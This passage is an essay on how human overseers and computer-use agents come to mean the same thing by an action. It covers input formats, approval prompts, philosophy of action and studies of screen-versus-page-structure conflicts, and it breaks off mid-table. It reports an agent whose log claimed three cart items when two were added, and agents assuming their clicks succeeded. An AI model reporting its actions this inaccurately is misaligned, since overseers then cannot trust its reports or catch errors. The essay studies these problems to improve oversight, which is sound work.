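# Shared representations between human overseers and AI agents that act in software interfaces

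## What the agent receives and what the overseer sees

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's tasks, such as booking a shuttle or completing a form, by operating the interfaces of websites and desktop programs. It clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, or it sends commands and scripts that do the same work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer models for this purpose. The agents still make mistakes, some of them serious or hard to reverse, so developers commonly have an overseer, a person who can understand, approve, correct or stop what the agent does. The overseer usually looks at a screen or reads a written log, while the agent may work from the underlying code, so the two can reach different conclusions about what happened.

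*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a case from a user study. The task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown to an online cart using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype in which an agent operates a browser and reports on its progress. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the log, which showed that three items had gone into the cart, but the cart in the browser contained two.

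It was the only failure among nine completed attempts at the task, and its consequences were minor, but the same thing could happen with a bank transfer. What does it take for an agent and its overseer to mean the same thing by a phrase such as "add the pizza to the cart"? In ordinary speech, that phrase covers the command the agent sent to the browser, the sentence recorded in the log, and the change that the shop's software made, or failed to make, to the order.

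### The agent loop

Google's *Computer use*, a developer guide to its Gemini models, describes how such an agent works in four steps. An application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a certain point. The application carries out the action, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop".

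The model acts on the computer through a program that developers call the harness, which carries out its actions and returns observations. The model learns what an action did only from what the harness returns. Anthropic's rules require the harness to return an image when the model asks for a screenshot, but after a click the text "OK" is enough. That "OK" means only that the click went through, even if the shopping cart it was meant to update did not change. OpenAI's "completed" status is similarly easy to misread. According to OpenAI's guide, "completed" on a requested action means only that the model has finished writing the request, and the application still has to run it.

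Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the results, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not explain how the third item got into the TangleTown log. One possible explanation is that the agent assumed the cart had changed because its click was delivered.

### Input formats

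Agents usually reuse views built for other consumers: screenshots for people, the document object model for scripts, and the accessibility tree for assistive technology such as screen readers (Iqbal, 2026, *What It Is, Not What It Says*).

A screenshot comes closest to what a human user sees. It preserves layout, colour and the way windows overlap. It leaves out anything below the visible part of the page, so an agent that relies on screenshots may have to scroll and take another before it can choose a button there. Screenshots can also miss an animation or a brief error message that appears between two captures. Small targets are another difficulty. In *Building Browser Agents*, an account of running a browser agent product, Vardanyan (2025) reports that models often missed the right day in calendar widgets with cells 24 pixels across.

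The document object model (DOM) is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code and that scripts can then alter. It includes off-screen text and text that the page hides from human visitors. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *Whose Agent Are You?* that a DOM-based agent has a different "information boundary" from a person. Raw DOM is also bulky. In Vardanyan's example, a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML, most of them wrappers and decoration. The markup alone also gives a poor idea of how the page looks.

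The accessibility tree reduces the same text box to two lines, one for the heading and one for the box, each with its role, label and reference number. Browsers and operating systems generate this tree through their accessibility interfaces. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across platforms, lists a different interface for each system, including UI Automation on Windows and the AX protocol on macOS. The tree leaves out much of the interface's information. Programs such as Google Sheets and Figma draw their contents on a canvas, an area that a script paints, and the tree has no entries for the individual items painted there. Buttons that developers left unlabeled appear in the tree with no indication of what they do. Iqbal notes that the tree also omits hidden form fields, although the browser submits them with the rest of the form. An agent reading the tree would therefore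 miss part of what its click sends.

The harness may further reduce what the model receives. By default, Anthropic's *Browser use tool* returns only visible elements and has the harness stop at 50,000 characters. *Tactile* (2026), a system for desktop agents, reduces hundreds or thousands of tree entries to a compact "model-facing view" and keeps the full version for debugging.

Many agents therefore use mixtures. One common method draws numbered boxes on a screenshot so that the model can answer with a number, which works well until a dense page fills up with overlapping labels. Another sends the screenshot and the tree together. The choice has measurable effects. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, gave models 2,910 short web tasks, such as setting two filters on the correct one of three similar tables; people needed 2.7 steps on average. GPT-5 mini, a small model from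 2025, passed 83.1% of them when it received a screenshot plus the accessibility tree and named its targets by identifier. With the screenshot alone, and coordinates for targets, it passed 48.9%. For the stronger GPT-5.4 the order reversed slightly, at 81.5% with the tree and 83.8% without. The experiment changed input and output together, so it cannot show which of them mattered more. It does show that the same model with the same instruction on the same page may press the right button in one format and the wrong one in another. (Pixels and page structure can also contradict each other outright, which is a separate problem.)

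### Output formats

An agent's actions come in three main forms. One is the coordinate click, which is a pair of numbers. In OpenAI's guide, a left click at x = 405, y = 157 selects a search field, but the numbers alone don't identify the target. Interpreting them requires the screenshot they refer to and the scale they use. Google's models use a scale of 0 to 1,000 on each axis whatever the screen size, so a click at (450, 120) lands on pixel (648, 108) of a 1,440 by 900 window. *Tactile* uses one coordinate system for everything because agents commonly mix up screenshot pixels, the scaled pixels of high-resolution displays and positions on the whole desktop.

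With an element command, the model names an entry in the list it has just received. *Snapshots*, from the documentation for the browser-automation tool Playwright, gives the example of a checkbox tagged "e10", which the model can ask to click by that tag. Anthropic recommends such references where a page has a usable tree, because they still work after a layout shift that would make a coordinate click miss. However, they last only until the page changes, and only the harness has the table that links each tag to a button, so a person who reads "click e10" learns no more than from a coordinate. Playwright also accepts selectors, which identify an element by properties such as its role and label and are easier for a person to read.

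Scripts are the form of action furthest removed from a single click. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface, which lets one call combine many actions with loops and conditions. The script's text doesn't show which branch ran or how many times a loop repeated. An overseer who approves one call may be approving twenty clicks. Anthropic's browser tool can also run scripts inside a page, but only if a developer enables the option.

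### What the overseer gets

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that offers most of the displays now in use. Before work begins, the user sees a plan in ordinary sentences and can edit it. The designers chose sentences over a Python program, which would have been more flexible, because people find sentences easier to understand. During the work, one half of the window shows text about each action and the other half shows a live view of the browser. Summaries replace the details as steps finish, screenshots accumulate, and the task ends with a final answer. The record of steps, reasons and screenshots is the trace. When the system classes a pending action as risky, it interrupts the work with an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take that action.

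The agent writes the text in the trace. Magentic-UI's browser agent returns a list of the actions it performed and a screenshot of the final page. Its designers adapted it from WebSurfer, an earlier agent that Kang and colleagues classify as working mainly from the accessibility tree, with help from numbered marks. So the participant with the pizza probably worked from a rendered page and a column of sentences, while the agent worked from a list of labelled elements.

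Some tools include separate descriptions of an action for the machine and for the person. Each click from a recent Gemini model comes with coordinates and a sentence of "intent", such as clicking the search box to type a destination. Mintlify's *accessibility snapshots*, a guide to Playwright with older parameter names, gives an example in which the command to press an "Add to Cart" button contains a human-readable description, meant for permission prompts, and a reference number, which determines where the click goes. The command itself does not ensure that the description and the number refer to the same button.

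How an overseer can use these displays depends on when they look. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from a single company, and found four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. Controls and plans shape the agent's actions before the individual actions are specified. The overseer can judge a particular click only when watching live, answering a prompt or reviewing the result.

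A person watching live can see the screen change and can pause the agent or take over the mouse, but it is hard to keep watching. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% reported reviewing changes step by step. Those figures concern software work in general, and people may behave differently when using agents for tasks such as shopping for pizza. However, participants in the Magentic-UI study also wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

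A person answering a prompt has to judge an action before it has a result, so they depend on the description. In Magentic-UI, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt and scrolling never does. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask. The person can then approve or refuse, although several participants wanted to propose an alternative. Because Claude can send several actions in one turn, Anthropic tells developers to put any human check before each action rather than once per turn; otherwise a whole purchase could go through between two checks. Adding an item to a cart is easy to reverse and may never prompt anyone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) would let low-risk navigation run with a log and a check afterwards, and reserve previews and confirmations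 for high-impact actions such as payments.

Someone who reviews the run afterwards can compare the log with the cart, which the person at the prompt could not do, but can no longer prevent anything. Reviewing is also laborious. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back." Traces made for engineers can make review easier. *Tactile* records enough to tell whether a target was missing from what the model received, present but filtered out, or clicked successfully without anyone verifying the effect. A record like that could have helped to show where the third TangleTown item went missing, but the participant had a log meant for users and a browser next to it.

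### Two meanings of "grounding"

Research on agents uses "grounding" for two different things. In work on interfaces, it means finding an element on the screen, which a model could do perfectly with no human present. *GoClick* (2026) defines this task as c = g(I, L; φ), where a model g with parameters φ takes a screenshot I and a phrase L, such as "the blue submit button", and predicts the element's coordinates c as a box or a centre point.

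In the study of conversation, grounding is the process by which partners signal and check understanding until they have enough of it for their purpose. The understanding they establish together is called common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes this account from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who described the process in 1991. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes this communicative grounding from referential grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for, but notes that the two are related.

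The difference matters for the overseer because an agent can locate the "Add to cart" button exactly and still misunderstand which pizza the user wants. From here on, "grounding" has only its conversational meaning, and "element location" means finding something on a screen.

### One action in five forms

In this invented example, a restaurant's page shows a Hawaiian pizza, a size menu that the site has set to "medium", and an "Add to cart" button. The cart is empty. The agent presses the button once.

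| Form | The action | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate click | `click(x=1032, y=618)` | What was at that point |
| Element command | `click(ref="e41")` | Which button e41 stands for |
| Line of script | `page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Add to cart' }).click()` | Which dish, and what size |
| Log sentence | "Added the Hawaiian pizza to the cart." | The size, the price, and whether the cart changed |
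| Change to the order | From empty to one medium Hawaiian pizza, $19 | How the change came about, and whether the user wanted a medium |

The first three rows are instructions, and the browser can carry out any of them in full while the cart stays empty, for instance because the kitchen has just run out of pineapple. The instructions also fail under different conditions. If a banner loads at the top and pushes everything down, the coordinate click may hit the size menu, while the element command still reaches the button. If the restaurant renames the button "Add to order", the script finds nothing, but the coordinate click still works. A menu page with a dozen dishes might have a dozen buttons with the same label. Anthropic's browser tool has a search function that gives "add to cart button" as a sample query and returns up to twenty matches.

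The log sentence is a claim about a result, and it is the version most overseers will read. It names the pizza, which none of the instructions do. It omits the size, which the agent never chose and which appears only in the change to the order. These last two rows did not match in the TangleTown case, where the log had three items and the cart had two.

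## When two descriptions refer to the same action

The coordinate click, the element command, the line of script, the log sentence and the change to the order could be five different things or five descriptions of one action. Philosophers have argued over this kind of question since the 1950s. Their examples involve pumps, planks and light switches, but they also apply well to a person who has to approve a click.

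### One act, many descriptions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" denies that the question applies. The University of Notre Dame's online essay *Anscombe's Intention* includes the example of a man sawing a plank that belongs to someone called Smith. The man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank, yet the two descriptions refer to the same action.

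Elizabeth Anscombe's best-known case is a man who works a pump, knowing that someone has poisoned the water. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each description gives the intention behind the one before it. He is also beating out a rhythm with the pump. This description is just as true, but if anyone asked him why he was doing it, he could say he hadn't noticed.

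The pizza order has a similar series. The agent clicks at (1032, 618) to press "Add to cart", presses the button to put the Hawaiian pizza in the cart, and does that to get the user some dinner. "Ordering a medium" is another true description of the same click, but it has no place in the series, because the site had already set the size. (Whether software has reasons in Anscombe's sense is a separate dispute. The overseer certainly has them.)

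*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, develops the same view. In one example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. We can expand the description of an act to include more of its effects, which Davidson calls the "accordion effect", a term he borrows from Joel Feinberg, but the act itself gets no longer. A queen who pours poison into a king's ear has finished her act when her hand stops moving, although we can't call it a killing until he dies.

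In one of Davidson's examples, an officer presses a button, thinking it will summon a steward with a cup of tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer pressed the button intentionally and sank the ship unintentionally, but these are two descriptions of the same action.

Davidson also distinguishes a particular event from a sentence that reports one. "Doris capsized the canoe yesterday" is true if there was at least one capsizing, and it doesn't refer to a particular one. Likewise, "Added the Hawaiian pizza to the cart" is true even if the agent added it twice, so a user can't conclude from that line that the agent clicked only once.

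### Approving an act under one description

Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain. That man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius. According to Davidson, an act is intentional only under a particular description, so replacing that description with another true one can make a true sentence false.

Approval works the same way. If a prompt reads "Press 'Add to cart'?" and the user agrees, she has approved the press but not the ordering of a medium, even though they are the same action. If the developer says she approved that click and she replies that she never agreed to a medium, both are telling the truth. A record that stores only the click and her "yes" therefore omits the wording she agreed to, which is essential.

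Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), would have said there were two acts all along. Friggieri sets out the dispute in *The Individuation of Actions*. In Goldman's opening example, a chess player moves his hand, frightens away a fly, moves his queen, checkmates his opponent, gives the opponent a heart attack and wins his first game. Goldman counts six acts, while Anscombe and Davidson count one, provided the player did everything else by moving his hand.

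Goldman argues that John's turning on the light and his flipping the switch are two acts, because John turns on the light by flipping the switch but doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light, and a relation that runs only one way can't hold between a thing and itself. Anscombe replied that the US President is Commander-in-Chief by being President, and not the other way round, yet the President and the Commander-in-Chief are one person. Another of Goldman's arguments uses the rule that identical things share all their properties. Suppose John's piano playing sends Smith to sleep and wakes Brown. Goldman argues that John's playing caused Smith to doze off but his waking Brown did not, so the playing and the waking must be two acts. Friggieri answers that John's waking Brown did cause Smith to doze off, since it was the same event as the playing, and that saying so sounds wrong only because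 it doesn't explain anything. That reply is consistent, though accepting it means accepting some very odd sentences.

A defender of Goldman could extend the argument to the cart and say that the press and the ordering of a medium are different acts, because the user approved only the first. Davidson's treatment of Hamlet blocks this inference, because approval, like intention, depends on the description. The disagreement matters little for oversight, since on both views the user did not agree to a medium. Goldman would say that she approved one act out of several, and Davidson that she approved one act under one of its descriptions.

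Counting actions would be a poor basis for rules about approval. The philosopher Joseph Ulatowski tested both accounts in experiments and found that how people distinguish between actions depends on whether the outcomes are morally good or bad. The same person might therefore interpret a rule such as "one approval per action" differently when the outcomes are good than when they are bad.

An instruction and a log also fail in different ways, even when their words are nearly identical. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. The TangleTown order involved both mistakes, because the order didn't match the instruction and the agent's log didn't match the order. The agent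 had written the log about its own actions, but the participant read it as if a separate observer had written it.

### Four levels of description

Anyone who wants to compare thousands of recorded clicks needs a fixed set of descriptions. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, built one called MAP, short for Multi-level Action Parsing. They designed it for studying how people and agents use computers, and not for supervising agents, but its levels separate several things that an overseer might have in mind. Applied to the invented pizza page, its labels might come out like this:

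| Level | What the label records | The press on "Add to cart" |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The mouse or keyboard input | primary click |
| Functions and consequences | What the input does to an element, and what changes as a result | select (button) → create (list item) |
| Methods | The procedure that a run of actions carries out | add (Hawaiian pizza) in (website) |
| Goals | The intended outcome of the task | Order a pizza for dinner |

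Fixed rules assign the operations and functions. These rules must account for context, since Shift+H types a capital letter in a text field but jumps to a heading when a screen reader is running. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, fills in the rest from the recorded actions and their interface context, without screenshots or information about whether the task succeeded. It picks consequences and methods from closed lists (13 methods) and writes the goals as free text.

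If the kitchen has run out of pineapple and the cart stays empty, the second row changes to "select (button) → none". The third row would probably stay the same, because the model is instructed in MAP to label the subgoal that an action contributes to, regardless of the action's immediate effect. A failed attempt to add a pizza is therefore still part of "add". An overseer who read only the methods could make the same mistake as the TangleTown participant. No row includes the price, and the size would appear only if the model included it in the item's name, which is supposed to be the shortest that fits.

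To check the labels, the researchers annotated 2,342 actions by hand, from 30 recordings of sighted people, screen-reader users and agents. The pipeline agreed with them on 77.3% to 87.3% of actions, depending on the field, with the highest agreement on consequences. Agreement on methods was 79.5% overall, but 93.0% for one group of agent recordings and 63.4% for another. Most of the method errors they inspected were disagreements about where one procedure ended and the next began. In only 6.6% did the pipeline and the annotator mark the same stretch but name it differently. For most of the recordings, the standard was a single annotator's judgement, after two annotators had reached substantial agreement on three pilot recordings. The paper gives no agreement figure for goals or for the field that names the specific item, which an overseer would need to identify the pizza.

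Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues then compared eight sighted people, eight blind people and two agents on the same 30 tasks. One agent worked in its default mode and the other through a screen reader. The table shows one of their three measures, a score from 0 to 100 that compares how often short sequences of labels recur. They scored the second level in two ways.

| Who is compared | Operations | Functions and consequences | Methods | Goals |
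|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted and blind people | 33.2 | 41.1 and 27.7 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Default agent and sighted people | 42.8 | 51.1 and 41.5 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| Screen-reader agent and blind people | 88.7 | 57.8 and 44.2 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Sighted people with one another | 86.2 | 72.1 and 61.1 | 76.8 | 77.5 |

Sighted and blind people look very different at the level of clicks and keys but much more alike at the level of methods, where the default agent resembled sighted people almost as closely as they resembled one another. Similarity doesn't rise steadily between these levels, though, and the screen-reader agent doesn't fit the pattern in absolute terms. Its similarity to blind participants is already high at the level of clicks and keys because they all used the keyboard for everything and "keypress" is a broad label. At the level of methods, its similarity to them is close to the 71.4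 that blind people scored with one another, so it did converge on them in relative terms.

Some agreement about goals, the highest level, was to be expected because everyone received the same tasks. In 7 of the 30 tasks, sighted and blind people were less alike in their methods than in their operations. In one of these tasks, the sighted participants checked their work and closed windows while the blind participants did neither, a difference that could not be seen from the clicks and keypresses alone. Agents usually reached the same main goal as people but often left out extras such as looking for help or closing spare tabs.

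### Five tests for meaning the same thing

MAP can show that two recordings match at some level, but it can't determine which level has to match for an agent and its overseer to mean the same thing by an action.

Under the narrowest criterion, two descriptions refer to the same action when they specify the same input event. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give the example of clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S. The criterion counts these as different actions, though hardly any overseer would care which one the agent used. It also wrongly counts two clicks at the same coordinates as the same action when the page has shifted between them.

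Requiring the same change in the interface works for the Save button, since both inputs save the file, but it fails when different outcomes look the same on screen. For example, a user tells the agent to send this year's budget to her accountant. The agent picks the right address and a file called "budget.xlsx", and the mail program shows that the message was sent. But an earlier step overwrote the file with last year's figures. The screen looks the same as it would if the agent had sent the right figures. A prompt about the recipient would not have helped, since she approved the recipient.

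We could instead require that the two descriptions refer to the same effect in the world. This test catches the error in the budget example, because the accountant ends up with the wrong numbers. But an action's effects continue indefinitely, as Davidson's accordion shows. A pizza order changes the restaurant's stock of pineapple, a server's records and perhaps how the delivery driver spends the evening. No two parties will ever have all of these effects in mind, so somebody has to specify which ones count.

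Two descriptions that share a goal may still refer to different actions. If a user asks for a pizza for under $15, the agent can enter a discount code, or it can accept a free trial membership that takes $5 off today and renews at $10 a month. Both get the user the same pizza for under $15. People usually mean a shared goal when they say that someone has understood them, but most would say that the agent had misunderstood them if it chose the membership.

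Davidson's account of wanting suggests a better test. When I turn on the light, I do it at a precise moment and in a particular way, but when I only want to turn it on, any one of an indefinitely large number of acts would satisfy me. Instructions and approvals are like wants. "Add the pizza to the cart" covers many possible acts, and a misunderstanding is a disagreement about which acts it covers.

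An overseer and an agent mean the same thing by a description of an action, in a given situation, when they agree on which ways of carrying it out would be acceptable. Formally, let *d* be the description and *V* the set of ways the agent could carry out the action in that situation, including side effects. Let *O(d)* be the members of *V* that the overseer would accept, and *A(d)* those that the agent would treat as permitted. The condition is then *O(d)* = *A(d)*.

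This gives the right answer in the hard cases. Both sets include Ctrl+S and the Save button. Only the agent's set includes the trial membership, and the same is true of the budget with last year's figures if the agent would go by the file name alone. If both sets include a medium pizza, it doesn't matter that nobody mentioned the size.

The definition also separates two kinds of misunderstanding. If *A(d)* contains something that *O(d)* lacks, the agent may do what the overseer would have refused. If *A(d)* leaves out something in *O(d)*, the agent stops to ask about things the overseer would have allowed, or gives up on a task it could have finished. Safety mainly requires that *A(d)* fall inside *O(d)*, but that isn't enough for shared meaning, because an agent that permitted itself nothing would meet the condition without completing any task.

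I think this is the definition that oversight needs, because overseers judge a variant whenever they approve, correct or stop an action. People can also test it before the agent acts by asking, for example, whether a large would do if the medium has sold out.

 

An agent and its user can mean the same thing by an action even if the action fails. The TangleTown agent and its user may have agreed completely about what would count as adding three items, but the cart still held two. Anscombe similarly asks how a man who directs a project without seeing it can be said to know what is being done if nobody carries out his orders. An overseer who relies on a log is in the same position, and needs evidence about the result as well as agreement about the instruction. From here on, "meaning the same by an action" has the sense just defined and does not imply that the action worked.

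The most serious objection comes from Davidson's own point about Hamlet. The definition relies on the overseer's verdicts, which depend on how the variants are described. A user may approve "sending budget.xlsx to the accountant" but reject "sending the accountant last year's figures", even though both describe the same variant. So *O(d)* has no fixed membership until someone decides how to describe the variants to her, which was the original problem.

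One answer is to count only the verdict the overseer would give after learning every fact that would change it. The budget is then clearly outside her set, whatever the prompt called it. But nobody, including the overseer, can write that set down. She may have no verdict on some variants until someone asks, and the wording of the question may then affect the verdict she forms. For example, she has probably never considered whether she would accept a pizza that is Hawaiian on only one half.

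The definition therefore works better for finding misunderstandings than for ruling them out. If the overseer and agent disagree about a single variant, they don't mean the same thing, but however many they agree on, others remain untested. This limitation may be tolerable for ordinary purchases, because a few questions about size, seller, price and recurring charges cover most of what could go wrong. It is more worrying when an agent finds a route that the overseer would never have thought to forbid.

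## When the screen and the page structure disagree

An agent and its overseer can agree on what an instruction allows and still get a bad result because they disagree about the situation. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a train ticket if the price is under £50. Both would accept a purchase at £48 and reject one at £55. The screen shows £55, but the agent buys the ticket because it is working from page structure that its harness saved a few seconds earlier, when the price was £48.

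The rendered screen and the page structure are both representations of an interface, meaning forms in which a person or an agent receives its state. The page structure is the machine-readable representation, chiefly the DOM and the accessibility tree. A divergence is a difference between two representations of the same interface at the moment of an action.

### Five kinds of divergence

Some content appears in only one representation. If an airline's site paints its seat map on a canvas, a passenger can see which seats are free, but an agent that reads the accessibility tree may not find them. Elements also often lack descriptions. In the newer of the interface collections that *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, and for input controls the figure was 73%. Both figures are upper limits, because meaningful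 images can't be distinguished from decorative ones in the data.

Screenshots also miss some things that a person at the same browser would see. When a user opens the list of countries on a delivery form, the browser may draw the menu itself, outside the page. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that the page-screenshot functions of Selenium and Playwright, two common automation tools, leave such menus out. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns developers that the model can seem to be failing at the task when the real problem is that it can't see the menu.

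Hidden and off-screen content is usually present in the page structure but invisible to the overseer. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy dialog on top of the form. On the screen the dialog blocks the form, but the tree lists the dialog's buttons and the form's fields at the same level. An agent that read the tree tried to operate the form behind the dialog, while one that read a screenshot recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places and ran out of steps. Some harnesses filter the tree before the agent reads it. The one in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) drops elements that are off-screen, undisplayed or covered, which brings the agent's input closer to what a person sees at that moment but also removes text that is one scroll away.

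A stale snapshot is a copy of the page structure that was correct when the harness made it but is now out of date. For example, the harness might save the page's code, then take the screenshot after a clock or share price on the page has updated. The model receives both together and may get no indication that they come from different moments. The train ticket example is a case of this.

A control's name in the page's code can differ from its visible text without anyone having made a mistake. Developers can give a control a separate name for assistive technology, so a button that displays "Basket (2)" might have the name "View your order". If the agent's log uses that name, the overseer will look for a button with that text and not find it on the screen. Vardanyan describes a related problem with help text, which some sites show beside a field but place at the end of the page's code, with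 nothing linking it to the field.

Even if the representations agree when the agent receives them, the interface may change before the agent acts. For example, a newsletter pop-up may cover the "Add to cart" button while the model is deciding where to click. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but the screen's own changes made it invalid before the agent carried it out. They cite an average delay of 6.51 seconds between observing and acting on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The agent's own steps can have the same effect, for example when one opens a dialog over a point that the agent chose from an earlier screenshot.

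Attackers can also create divergences deliberately, so all of these are security problems as well.

### Which representation a model follows

*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which source a model follows when it receives a screenshot and page structure that conflict. Each of the 735 probes combines a real screenshot with page structure and a question about one detail, such as the text on a highlighted button. In one probe, the button on the screen reads "Reservations", but the researchers have changed its text in the DOM to "Budget Truck".

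The probes come from several sources:

| Probes | Number | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | 120 | Edited structure |
| Icons, images and switches on phones | 50 | Edited structure |
| Icons and text labels in desktop programs | 60 | Edited structure |
| Phone elements listed but possibly not on the screen | 250 | Already in the data |
| Live web pages from 38 sites | 225 | Already on the page |
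| Visible phone controls | 30 | None (a check on perception) |

In this paired design, the model answers the same question with both sources in agreement, with only the page structure changed, with only the screenshot changed, and with each source alone. If it answers "Reservations" when the sources agree and "Budget Truck" when only the DOM text has changed, the DOM text must have caused the difference. The model chooses from fixed options in shuffled order, and a program checks its answer against the correct string, so no other model has to judge it.

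A wrong answer could simply mean that the model can't read the screenshot. The main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), excludes those cases. Let *aᵢ* be the value on the screen in probe *i* and *bᵢ* the conflicting value in the structure. Let *C* be the set of probes for which the model answers *aᵢ* from the screenshot alone. Then:

PFG = (number of probes in *C* answered with *bᵢ* when the model has both sources) ÷ (number of probes in *C*)

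Suppose a model takes 20 probes and reads 18 correctly from the screenshot. When it also receives the edited structure, it gives the structure's value for 9 of those 18. Its PFG is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. If it also gives the structure's value for the two probes it misread, it has followed the structure in 11 of 20 cases, or 55%, but its PFG is still 50% because the PFG excludes misread probes.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models with downloadable weights on the full set of probes and three OpenAI models on an earlier set of 310, which did not include the live pages. The last column covers live pages whose saved structure was out of date.

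| Model | Web text read correctly from the screenshot alone | PFG on web text | Followed the stale structure on live pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 69% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 57% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 71% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 75% | 88% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 45% | 45% |

Every model read most of the screenshots correctly but dropped many of those readings when the page structure contradicted them. A model might have guessed some answers from the rest of the page, so the four open models were also given a tight crop of the button alone. Counting only the probes that a model could read from the crop barely changed the gap.

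Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to follow the page structure because it copies the string it was given. In a further experiment, the researchers blanked out the model's internal input for just the conflicting words, and its answer returned to the screen's value in 63% of the cases where it had followed the structure. Blanking an equal amount of random structure did so in 3%. For icons and switches on phones, where copying is harder, five of the seven models followed the screen's value in 80% to 98% of conflicts.

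On the unedited pages, the four open models followed stale values in the page structure far more often than descriptive labels that differed from the visible text. The results cover the 182 of 225 live probes where two annotators agreed on what the screen showed. The models followed the labels at most 8% of the time. The table gives the rates for stale values, which come from only 42 probes on 11 sites. An old price looks like a current one, so it is harder to spot than a label that clearly describes something else.

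Elements that were listed in the page structure but missing from the screen also misled most of the models. In 114 probes, the structure of a phone screen listed an element that two people confirmed was not visible. Three of the open models still reported the element as visible in 75% to 99% of these probes. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in 19%, although it was among the worst at handling conflicting text.

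Following the structure is sometimes right. When the researchers made the target unreadable by blurring it, two models used correct structure to recover the right answer in 95% and 100% of cases. The study defines the on-screen value as correct, but the models' neutral prompt did not specify which source to trust. With a prompt stating that the screenshot was authoritative, GPT-5.4's PFG on web text fell from 51% to 5%. The study therefore partly measures a default that developers can change. For oversight, though, the screen is the right standard because it is what the overseer sees. Two human annotators who received both sources picked the on-screen value in about 95% of cases and the structure's value in 3%. Their task was to pick the on-screen value, which may partly explain why their results differed from the models'.

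Zhang and colleagues argue that the next generation of models won't automatically fix the problem, since the larger Qwen3-VL-30B did worse on conflicting text than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The OpenAI results point the other way, because GPT-5.4 had a smaller gap than the older GPT-4o. They queried GPT-5.4 in June 2026, and it is well behind current models. They tested no Claude or Gemini models. No one seems to have published a repeat with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the percentages may not apply to them.

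### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent that misreads a label also presses the wrong button, using an Android emulator and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. They swapped the text of two elements in the list that the agent received and left the screen unchanged. Three open models, which acted by giving an element's number in the list, chose the wrongly named element in 80% to 100% of cases. Of the 36 emulator taps for which the researchers could check the landing page, 25 opened the wrong page.

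An agent that receives correct information after its first mistake could in principle recover. The researchers tested this with 62 web episodes of up to six clicks. When the screen and the page structure matched throughout, the three models completed 77% to 86% of the episodes. When the two conflicted at the first step only, the models recovered from a wrong first click in 41% to 63% of cases if the task normally took one click, but in at most 3% if it took two or more. That low figure is partly due to the choice of tasks, because 30 of the 62 episodes required pressing buttons in sequence, and one wrong press may make recovery impossible. Online purchases are often similar, so an overseer who steps in at the third click may be too late.

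The study then compares four arrangements on identical web actions. The first has no defence. The second uses a "pixel-priority" prompt that tells the model to trust the screenshot. The third, a certificate check, crops the screenshot around the chosen element and blocks the action if the target isn't visible there. The fourth, a consistency gate, makes the same check but, if it fails, searches the screen for an element that does match. The ranges cover four open models.

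| Arrangement | Wrong or missing action, swapped text | Acted on the wrongly named element | Acted on a stale element | Extra model queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96–100% | 93–98% | 69–95% | 0 |
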